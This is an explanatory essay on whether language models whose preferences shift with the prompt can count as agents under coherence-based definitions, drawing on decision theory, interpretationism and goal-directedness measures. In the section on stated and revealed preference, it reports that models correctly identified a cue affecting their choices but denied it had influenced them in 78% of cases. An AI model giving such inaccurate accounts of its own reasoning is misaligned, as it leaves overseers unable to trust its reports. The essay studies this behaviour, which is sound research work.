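# Prompt-Dependent Preferences and Coherence-Based Definitions of Agents

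## Background: preferences, utility functions and prompts

Many definitions of agency in economics and AI safety research are based on consistent choice. They count a system as an agent if one stable utility function fits its choices. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the system prefers the option with the higher expected number. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to classify under these definitions. They carry out long tasks as if pursuing goals, but many of their preferences are prompt-dependent, meaning that the preferences change with the text given to the model even when the options stay the same.

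In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, thousands of pairs of tasks and had it pick one task from each pair and carry it out. With no further instruction, a comic story set in the television series *Outlander* was among its three favourites. The researchers then put the same tasks after a paragraph that began "You are a mathematician to your core." With that paragraph, a programming problem about coprime integers rose to the top three, and the three lowest-ranked tasks were all fiction, including a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends.

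Shorter text can also change a model's choices. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups of people they would rather save from death. In one variation, they replaced the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant" with a one-sentence role such as "You are a poor person." The assigned role was one of seven kinds of cue, which on average shifted the rate at which models chose a given group by 15 percentage points. In one case, DeepSeek saved six old people over five young ones by default, but with a cue in favour of the young, it saved the young in five of eight runs.

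### Stated and revealed preference

To prefer A to B is, roughly, to rank A above B as something to have or do, all things considered. Philosophers usually treat this ranking as an attitude that underlies choice, since a person can have preferences between options they will never be offered. Researchers who experiment on language models mostly take a more behavioural approach. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves aside whether models are conscious or feel pleasure.

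A stated preference is what a system says it prefers when asked, while a revealed preference is what its choices or actions show it prefers. The distinction comes from economics, and in humans the two diverge systematically. They are harder to distinguish in a language model, because it both states preferences and acts by producing text. Wang and colleagues distinguish them by whether the choice has consequences. In one of their experiments, a model chooses between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. It writes its choice on the first line and then has to do the job it chose.

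By this standard, some studies of "revealed" preferences do not measure them. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to general moral questions with their answers to concrete scenarios, and treated the concrete answers as revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios were hypothetical, so the models faced no actual choice. The same objection applies to Blandfort and colleagues' questions about saving lives, since no one's life depended on the answers. It is unclear whether having to perform a task gives a model a stake in its choice, as money does for a human subject, but the design does ensure that the choice determines what the model does next.

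Models' reports about themselves can also be wrong about what influenced a choice. Some cues in the life-saving experiment and in a related test of social bias pushed choices in the opposite direction to the one intended. When Blandfort and colleagues later asked the models about a sample of these choices, in 78% of cases the models correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected them.

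### From choices to numbers

Suppose a chooser compares every pair in a collection of tasks. If the comparisons never form a cycle, one can rank the tasks from worst to best and give higher-ranked tasks higher numbers. Those numbers are a utility function. So far only their order matters, so 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as 1, 5 and 900.

Real choices waver, so experimenters fit a looser version. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on Gemma-3-27B, each of 10,000 tasks receives a score μ such that

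P(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal scores split the choices evenly, and a task that is one unit ahead wins about 84% of the time. Three repetitions of the whole measurement gave scores that correlated with the original ones at 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Under system prompts that expressed a liking or dislike for a single subject, such as cheese, the refitted scores correlated with the default ones at only 0.11.

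That second figure doesn't measure how fragile the model's preferences are in general. The default scores were still a decent guide when a task combined cheese with something else the model had preferences about. For example, the model's preference for maths still applied to a maths problem about cheese.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

An order of sure outcomes does not settle what to choose under risk. For that, decision theorists turn to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns lotteries, that is, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. In the formulation of the researcher Abram Demski, an outcome is itself a gamble, and so is any probability distribution over a finite set of gambles, so the prize in one lottery may be a ticket to another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions,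 or axioms, on a chooser's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, there is some mixture of A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the chooser prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A with some third lottery to a mixture of B with that same lottery in the same proportion.

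They proved that a chooser satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of u over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Utilities can be derived from preferences between gambles. Suppose a chooser likes proving a theorem most, writing a story less, and sorting a list least. The proof is assigned a utility of 1 and the sorting a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some probability at which the chooser is indifferent between the story for certain and a gamble that yields the proof with that probability and the sorting otherwise. If the probability is 0.7, the story has a utility of 0.7. By independence, this gamble can replace the story wherever the story appears. A coin toss between the story and the sorting is therefore worth exactly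 as much as a 35% chance of the proof, with sorting otherwise, and the chooser should prefer a 40% chance of the proof to the coin toss. Comparing the expected utilities, 0.40 and 0.35, gives the same result. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

Utilities summarise a chooser's choices but need not cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two directions of explanation: deriving preferences from utilities, and deriving utilities from preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result takes the second direction. Rational choosers, in the words of the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility, and they may lack the concept. A chooser could satisfy the axioms out of habit, or by looking up each answer in a table. So the theorem gives no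 reason to expect a neural network to store a utility function, and a failure to find one would not show that the network's choices are inconsistent.

The four axioms rest on an unstated assumption that a lottery is the same however it is described. Preferences range over outcomes and probabilities, not wording. A model could therefore satisfy all four axioms under each of two prompts and still rank the same two tasks in opposite orders.

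A set of choices is coherent if one utility function fits them all. A chooser is stable if it makes the same choice when the same options are presented in different words, roles or settings. A chooser that violates transitivity is incoherent and may be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades it would accept that together leave it with a sure loss. Gemma's change in preferences under the mathematician paragraph is a failure of stability. It becomes incoherence when we pool the choices made under both prompts and require a single utility function to fit them.

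### How a prompt conditions a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce an answer, the surrounding software samples a token, meaning it draws one according to those probabilities, then appends it to the text and runs the network again. The text the model works from at a given moment, including its own earlier answers, is its context. The network's internal settings normally stay fixed during use. A model's preferences at a given moment therefore depend on both those settings and the context.

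In these experiments, a *preference* is often a literal choice between two options. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees two tasks and must answer A or B before doing the one it picks. The researchers read the choice from the probabilities of the two letters as first token. If A has a probability of 0.8 and B of 0.2, sampling will yield A four times in five. The researchers run every pair in both orders because a model can favour an option for its position. Wang and colleagues found that several of their 20 models did this heavily, and they had to correct for it before comparing the tasks.

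Sampling alone makes answers vary, so a changed answer does not by itself show a changed preference. When Blandfort and colleagues repeated their life-saving questions without any cue, choice rates shifted by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 15 points when they added a cue. Chance does not explain a gap of that size, so the added text changed the probabilities of the answers.

Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the user's first message. Training teaches many models to give this block special weight, but the network receives it as part of the context, along with the rest of the text. Gemma-3-27B has no separate place for a system prompt, and Gilg and colleagues put their mathematician paragraph in the user's message.

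A model still plays a role when it is given no persona prompt. Developers first train a network to predict a large amount of text, which enables it to write as many different authors and characters. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to respond as a helpful assistant. This assistant is a persona, a character with its own pattern of preferences, and the model adopts it by default. Gilg and colleagues checked this by adding the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." The resulting utilities correlated at 0.975 with those they had measured without any persona prompt.

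Other personas ranked the tasks very differently. Among the assistant and six prompted characters, no two sets of utilities correlated above 0.51, and the correlation between the assistant's utilities and those of a character written to delight in cruelty was about −0.15. Theorists disagree about what a persona is and whether the preferences belong to it or to the model.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

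The difficulty for definitions of agency comes down to three claims, each plausible taken alone:

1. An agent must have one stable utility function.
2. Language models' choices fit no such function.
3. Language models are agents.

Anyone who accepts two of them has to reject the one that remains.

The case for calling language models agents rests on the tasks they now complete. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, working largely autonomously for 11 days. Claude produced 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reported that a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of a newer Claude model had reproduced the result.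 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the time as 30 hours.

It is hard to predict which lemma such a system will attempt next without assuming that it is trying to prove the theorem. However, people gave the system this goal through instructions, so the same sensitivity to context that makes a model's preferences unstable also lets it take on a goal. Also, even the first proof was the work of dozens of agents running the same model, which leaves open what should count as the agent.

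The claim that models' choices fit no stable utility function has content only if there are limits on what may count as an outcome. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that rates that history above all others. Some philosophers and researchers reject the claim on this basis. They argue that if writing a story as a mathematician and writing it as an assistant are different outcomes, then Gemma never reversed a preference. Others reject it on empirical grounds, arguing that choices grow more coherent as models become more capable and that the failures occur mainly in weak systems.

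Those who accept both the coherence-based definition and the evidence that language models' preferences depend on the prompt must deny that these models are agents, at least in the full sense. Some of them find this reassuring because they think a system without stable goals is less likely to persist in pursuing a harmful one. An older argument for the definition is that if systems with incoherent preferences can be exploited, pressure to avoid losses should push capable systems towards a single utility function, whatever today's models are like.

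A definition of agency can also drop the requirement of a stable utility function. One option is to judge agency by goal-directedness, which is how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues some goal. Another is interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. On either approach, the Fermat proof can count as evidence of agency even if the same model would rank two tasks differently under another prompt.

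A last group of theorists keeps the definition but applies it to the persona or the single conversation, and denies that the network is an agent. If personas are the agents, the assistant and the mathematician in the Gemma experiment are two agents with different preferences, and neither agent's preferences have changed.

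## What coherence-based definitions of an agent require

The claim that an agent must have one stable utility function comes in stronger and weaker versions. The strict version requires a system's choices to satisfy the axioms of decision theory without exception. Interpretationists require only that beliefs and desires explain the system's behaviour well enough, which means the behaviour must be mostly coherent. More recently, computer scientists have tried to quantify "well enough" by measuring how accurately a utility function predicts what a system does. These versions differ in how much inconsistency they allow and in what someone must decide before applying them: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which options it is choosing between, and over what period its choices count.

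### The strict definition

On the strict definition, a system is an agent if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms, so that some utility function represents them. The relevant axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's when the chooser knows the probabilities. If it doesn't know them, theorists usually turn to a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives both probabilities and utilities from choices. Wilder explains the theorem in *do llms have beliefs* as showing that anyone with "sufficiently coherent" preferences must act as if maximising expected utility under some assignment of probabilities, which we can call the chooser's beliefs. Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that such theorems are the usual theoretical justification for modelling a possible agent with a utility function.

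In the stronger, philosophical form of the definition, having beliefs and desires is just having preferences that the two functions can represent. A system with intransitive preferences would then have no beliefs or desires. Goldstein describes this view in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* and thinks it is too strong.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives an equally demanding definition for machines with inputs, an internal state, and outputs that depend on that state. An observer proposes a decision problem, with hidden facts and a goal, and a map from the machine's internal states to beliefs about those facts. After every input, the machine's new state must correspond to exactly the beliefs given by Bayes' theorem, and its outputs must be optimal given those beliefs. If both conditions hold, the machine paired with that decision problem is an agent.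 Its beliefs may be false, since the definition requires only that they be consistent, but a machine that only approximates Bayesian updating does not qualify.

The strict definition allows no inconsistency, so a single cycle among three options shows that a system violates the axioms. No finite experiment can show that a system satisfies them, because they cover every possible lottery. The theorems also assume that the chooser and its options are already specified, and they describe preferences at one time. They don't determine whether choices made on different days, or under different prompts, belong in the same set, so researchers must decide this before applying them.

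Random sampling can make a model's preferences incoherent even under a single prompt. If a model picks A over B nine times in ten and every answer counts as a preference, its preferences contradict each other. Counting only the likelier answer removes this contradiction, but Goldstein shows that it does not guarantee coherence. Suppose a model's answers reflect a 40% probability for the ranking A > B > C and 20% for each of B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. Asked to choose between two options, it gives each answer with the total probability of the rankings that favour it. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A with 60% probability each, so its likelier answers form a cycle.

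Goldstein leaves open the empirical question of how often real models spread their probability in this way. The scores fitted to Gemma's choices cannot settle it by themselves, because a scoring model of that kind rules out cycles by construction. It always gives the task with the higher score more than a 50% chance of being chosen. The test is how well the scores predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit.

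A definition can also be too easy to satisfy. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system, described by its inputs and outputs, has at least a trivial interpretation on which it acts optimally towards some goal given some beliefs. For instance, if no action makes the supposed goal more or less likely, all behaviour is optimal. They also found that the deterministic systems are exactly those whose behaviour is the only optimal behaviour under some interpretation, unless the interpretation also limits the system's memory. A language model that samples its answers therefore has an interpretation as a perfect optimiser, but without a memory limit, no such interpretation makes its behaviour the only optimal one.

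### Interpretationism

Interpretationism developed from a problem called radical interpretation. An interpreter meets a stranger, Karl, and must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words, knowing none of them at the start. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts two versions of the problem. Donald Davidson's interpreter works from Karl's behaviour, while David Lewis's may use all the physical facts about him, including his brain activity. In both versions, Karl's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make the best sense of the evidence. Davidson held that an interpreter must assume that a speaker is largely rational and has largely true beliefs.

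According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), a system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by the intentional strategy. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. They start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as the evidence requires. This definition can be applied to machines, because any system that meets the standard is an intentional system "whatever its innards" (Dennett, *Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

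Lewis was just as explicit that agents need not be ideally coherent. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, quotes letters in which Lewis calls decision theory "psychologically unrealistic" and describes it as an ideal that people somehow approximate. Lewis thought everyday psychology predicts only "a modicum of rationality". On Elliott's reading, the definition of belief and desire requires only that most agents, most of the time, mostly meet ordinary standards of rationality. Neither Lewis nor Dennett quantifies "mostly".

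An interpreter has to identify the system in advance but does not need a fixed list of options, because the interpretation must itself include an account of how the system understands its options. The period must be long enough to give many predictions a chance to fail. Lewis later wrote, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", which would have been right only if Karl were a unique being. So an interpreter may also need to know what kind of thing Karl is, and for a language model it is far from obvious which other systems are of the same kind.

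Language makes it easier to attribute beliefs and preferences, but it can also mislead. In one of Dennett's examples, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Any answer commits the customer to a more exact preference than he had. An experimenter who forces a model to choose between two tasks may likewise create the preference that the experiment records. Interpreters of language models also have little independent evidence. With an animal, one can assume drives such as feeding and fleeing and infer its beliefs from what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that nobody knows what drives to assume in a language model, if it has any. In plain conversation, a model's only actions are its utterances, so when it contradicts itself, no other behaviour shows which statement it believes. The problem is less severe when a model has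 to carry out the task it chose, or works for days on a proof.

Goldstein doubts that language models meet even the interpretationists' lower standard. If an organism maximises a fixed utility function in 95% of its decisions and chooses at random in the rest, an interpretationist can credit it with desires, because no theory explains its behaviour better than "it maximises utility, with some noise". Humans can also have desires despite their lapses, because psychologists can trace many of those lapses to particular biases that disturb a broadly coherent system. But Goldstein argues that a language model's behaviour can always be better explained by saying that it produces whatever its token probabilities favour.

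However, every physical system, including a person, has a lower-level explanation, and Dennett's test is whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behaviour well. One normally has to run a model to find its token probabilities, but Goldstein replies that these probabilities follow regularities of their own. If so, the dispute is about which regularities predict the most with the shortest description, which one can try to calculate.

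### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed such a calculation. They consider a system that receives inputs *x* and returns outputs *y* in discrete steps, and they compare two families of hypotheses about it. A device hypothesis is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall ahead". An agent hypothesis consists of a utility function and an error rate ε. It predicts that the system will take one of the best actions for that utility function with probability 1 − ε, and some other action with probability ε. Each family's prediction is a weighted average over its members, written M_d for devices and M_g for agents. If the two families start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

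P(agent | *x*, *y*) = M_g(*y* | *x*) / [M_g(*y* | *x*) + M_d(*y* | *x*)].

A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical description, "start heating when it is too cold", is about as simple as its description as an agent, "keep the temperature near the setting". AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead, is much easier to describe as an agent. Its mechanical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

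Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each candidate goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so a system can act quite inefficiently and still count as an agent.

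In another of their trials, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned back and went to another. When the agent hypotheses allowed only one goal, this path favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to one. The researchers then added hypotheses on which the goal could change, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, and the same path favoured the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one. A system can therefore change goals and still count as an agent on this measure, provided that changes are rare and the observer has allowed for them. A model that kept one set of preferences through a long conversation and another set through the next would fit the agent explanation much better than one whose preferences changed with every question.

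The observer must first specify the system's inputs and outputs, the environment, the candidate goals, the possible device rules and the weight of each. The resulting probability is relative to those choices, and it compares only two kinds of explanation. For example, a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps got a 92% probability of being a device, although neither kind of explanation predicted its path well.

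### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) drops the device hypotheses and compares a utility function's predictions with pure chance. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), applies to a causal model, which is a set of variables and a graph of which ones influence which. The observer labels some variables as decisions, D, and others as targets, T, which are the things the system might care about. The better the observer can predict the decisions by assuming that they optimise a utility function over T, the more goal-directed they are towards that function.

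To make predictions from a utility function U, one needs to know how competently the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues cover every level of competence. For each expected utility that the system could achieve, they take the most random pattern of behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing more than that level of success. When there is a single decision *d* in a situation *s*, these patterns have the form

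π′(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[U | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | *d*′, *s*]),

where the sum runs over all the available options *d*′. If β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. Let Π_U be the set of all these patterns and π the system's actual behaviour. Then

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ],

where Pa_D stands for whatever directly influences the decision and |D| is the number of options. In words, one finds the pattern that best predicts the system's behaviour and subtracts the accuracy of a blind guess. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If the observer does not know the utility function, MEG is the highest score that any function over T achieves.

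In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.19 nats. If it always does, its MEG is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options. Random behaviour scores 0, and so does any system with respect to a target it cannot influence. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because reversing the sign of the utility function predicts this behaviour just as well.

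The same method works for a model whose preference depends on the prompt. Suppose the model chooses task A over task B 90% of the time under prompt 1 and 10% of the time under prompt 2, and the prompts are equally common. If utility depends only on the task, the predicted probability of A, *p*, must be the same under both prompts. Since the model chooses each task half the time overall, the expected log score is ½ ln *p* + ½ ln(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = ½, which is a blind guess, so MEG is 0.

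Now let utility depend on the prompt as well, with A better under prompt 1 and B better under prompt 2. The best prediction gives the favoured task a probability of 90% each time. Its expected log score is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.33, compared with −0.69 for a blind guess. MEG is therefore about 0.37 nats. Less extreme cases fall in between:

| Chance of choosing A under prompts 1 and 2 | MEG if utility depends on the task only | MEG if utility depends on task and prompt |
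|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 90% and 60% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In the middle row, a single ranking of the tasks captures about two-thirds of what is predictable about the model's choices. The strict definition cannot describe this kind of partial fit.

The score also depends on how often each prompt occurs. If prompt 1 made up 95% of the cases in the top row, the model would choose A 86% of the time overall, and its MEG with respect to the task alone would rise from 0 to about 0.29, even though the model itself would be unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it was measured. They suggest looking at how behaviour changes under intervention, as in the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) paraphrases that definition as saying that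 agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if they knew that it affected the world differently.

The formula leaves the observer to decide whether a utility function may refer to the prompt. For systems built to follow instructions, MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the targets, because the measure otherwise misses part of their goal-directedness. But they warn that too broad a choice of targets makes the measure uninformative. Any deterministic system scores the maximum with respect to its own actions, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. A similar worry applies to the figure of 0.37 nats, because a simple rule, "A after prompt 1, B after prompt 2, with 10% errors", would get the same score. On Orseau and colleagues' measure, that rule is a device hypothesis. Since it is about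 as simple as the prompt-dependent utility function, the model would be a borderline case, like the thermostat.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such difficulties that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its path through one grid will often fit all three goals. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right of MEG, but it does not make the scores arbitrary. Once the observer has fixed the variables and conditions, the behaviour determines the score, and two observers who disagree can identify which assumption they disagree about.

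Experiments can also test whether a goal persists when a task is presented differently. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text-based grids to a goal square. Its performance did not change significantly when they reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. This is stability in a narrow sense, since only the layout changed and the task stayed the same. Adding a useless key to the grid had more effect. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so assuming that it was trying to reach the goal square still predicted its behaviour very well. Arghal and colleagues caution that a system may fail because a task is too hard for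 it, so a low score on a purely behavioural measure does not necessarily mean that the system lacks the goal.

### How the definitions classify a prompt-dependent model

Under the strict definition, a model is not an agent if changing the prompt reverses its preference between even one pair of tasks among thousands. This assumes that the choices under both prompts belong to one set and that the prompt is not part of the outcome. On these assumptions, the mathematician paragraph alone is enough for Gemma-3-27B to fail the definition.

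For an interpretationist, the answer depends on how much of the model's behaviour a single set of desires explains. If people mostly used Gemma as an assistant, its default preferences would predict most of its choices, and an occasional persona with very different preferences, such as the cruel one, would be the kind of exception that Lewis and Dennett allow. If every user assigned it a different character, no single set of desires would predict much of its behaviour.

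The predictive measures also make agency a matter of degree, but they require the observer to specify how common each prompt is, how often goals may change and what the utility function can depend on. For example, the 90/10 model scores 0 if utility can depend only on the task and 0.37 nats if it can also depend on the prompt.

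## Whether the prompt can count as part of what is preferred

A model that chooses task A under one prompt and task B under another has no stable ranking of the two tasks. It may still have a stable ranking of options that are described in more detail. For the model with 90/10 preferences, letting utility depend on the prompt as well as the task raised the score from 0 to 0.37 nats. A similar move would let a prompt-dependent model satisfy even the strict definition:

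1. We may describe options as finely as we like.
2. "Task A when asked in words W" is therefore a different option from "task A when asked in words V".
3. Choices are inconsistent only if they rank the same options in conflicting ways.
4. So a model that prefers A to B when asked in words W, and B to A when asked in words V, is not inconsistent.

Counting the prompt as part of the option gives Gemma-3-27B four options instead of two: a story and a maths problem, each with and without the mathematician paragraph. A single utility function fits both choices if it assigns 2 to the story without the paragraph and to the maths problem with it, and 1 to the other two options. It also ranks options across the two prompts, but no choice can test those rankings, because the model has already received one of the prompts when it chooses.

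By the same argument, ordinary cycles are consistent too. A question about A and B is a different text from a question about B and C, so if the whole text is part of each option, no option appears in two different questions. A model could then pick A over B, B over C and C over A under a single system prompt and still be consistent, because B in the first question would be a different option from B in the second.

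### The triviality objection

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed how little a utility function rules out when outcomes can be this detailed. Take any system, and let *h* be the history of everything it has observed and done so far. Now define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system takes action *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the system does, it gets the highest available utility. A robot that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. If a system acts at random, we can assign utility 1 to every action it sometimes takes, which makes it indifferent between them. A language model gives nearly every token some probability, so this construction would make it indifferent between nearly all possible answers while still counting it as coherent.

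Shah disputed the claim that coherence makes a system goal-directed, but the objection also applies to defining agency by coherence. If every possible system fits some utility function, the definition excludes nothing. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah but treats the issue as more complex. *Consequentialists* traces the problem to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which does not require utility functions to be simple.

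Decision theorists had the same worry decades earlier, when discussing a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. The first choice is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Allais thought a reasonable person could take the certain money in the first case and the chance of 500 million in the second. No utility function over money fits both answers, because both choices depend only on whether 0.11 · u(100) is greater than 0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0).

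One defence is that someone who gambles away a guaranteed fortune gets nothing *and* regrets it, which is a different outcome from just getting nothing. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that this saves the axiom only vacuously, because the axiom concerns choices that share an outcome and the redescribed choices no longer do. The redescription is also incomplete, since a person prone to regret would equally regret missing the 500 million. Baccelli and Mongin also found that a fully worked-out theory of regret could either keep the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. They quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that without limits on redescription "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

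Adding the prompt to a task's description has the same weakness. The label "a story, requested after the mathematician paragraph" shows that something changed, but not why the paragraph should lower the story's value or how it should affect a poem's.

### Limits on redescription

The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice denies that this is a cycle. He says there are two ways of staying at home, because it looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when the alternative is Rome. Under Broome's rule, this defence works only if the difference makes it rational for Maurice to prefer one way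 of staying at home to the other.

Sometimes a choice does seem to depend reasonably on what else is on offer. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who takes an apple from a full bowl but politely leaves the last one. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives a version with a cycle. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. She prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but she takes the small apple over the big one. The cycle disappears once we distinguish taking the big apple from taking it and leaving the host a small one. Since politeness is a reasonable thing to care about, Broome's rule seems to allow the distinction.

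However, the word "rational" in the rule is ambiguous. Baccelli and Mongin point out that it can mean only that the guest's choices make sense given her wish to be polite, or also that politeness is an appropriate aim. On the weaker reading, we could excuse almost any prompt-dependent choice by attributing a suitable wish to the model. On the stronger reading, we would need to know which aims are appropriate for a language model.

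James Dreier, another philosopher, would ask Maurice whether he cares what he is staying at home instead of. If he really does, his preferences are rational. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, they are irrational. This test is hard to apply to language models because their reports are poor evidence of what influenced their choices. When models in Blandfort and colleagues' experiment denied that a cue had affected their choice, they were in effect denying what would make their preferences rational under Dreier's test. Mamou also argues that the test can give the wrong result for people, and concludes that decision theory needs a separate account of which features of a situation matter to the chooser.

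Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all such limits. Suppose someone irrationally prefers *x* to *y* and would pay to get *x*. On Broome's rule the two outcomes are the same, so her utility function can't distinguish them and paying for *x* violates expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks the fault lies in her desire, not in her choice, which serves that desire. He considers the dispute largely verbal, because economists want a utility function over material goods that predicts what people buy, while philosophers want one that covers everything an agent ultimately cares about.

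Schwarz accepts that, on the philosophers' usage, any behaviour fits the theory. This is not a problem for his purpose, which is to describe how goals, beliefs and actions are connected. But a definition that is supposed to separate agents from other systems fails if any behaviour fits it, so anyone who uses coherence to define agents needs some kind of limit.

A more practical limit is to require, as Isaacs did in 2014, that a fitted utility function predict new choices. This doesn't require a view about what is rational, and it shows why describing options more finely is a problem. Gilg and colleagues' experiment had 6,000 tasks, which form about 18 million pairs. With one number per task, 6,000 numbers predict the choice in every pair, and any of those predictions could turn out wrong. If each option instead includes the full text of the question, every question has two options of its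 own. We would then need 36 million numbers to describe 18 million choices, and we couldn't use the choices we had already observed to predict the next one.

Including only the persona in the description takes far fewer numbers. Seven personas would need 42,000 numbers to cover about 126 million choices. Such a function could easily fail to fit those choices, for instance if the mathematician's choices formed cycles, so it passes Isaacs's test for those seven personas. It can't predict the choices of an eighth persona.

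### Information, instructions and wording

Whether a change in a model's preferences between prompts is evidence of incoherence depends on how the prompts differ. The new prompt may give the model information, give it an instruction or a role, or only reword the same options.

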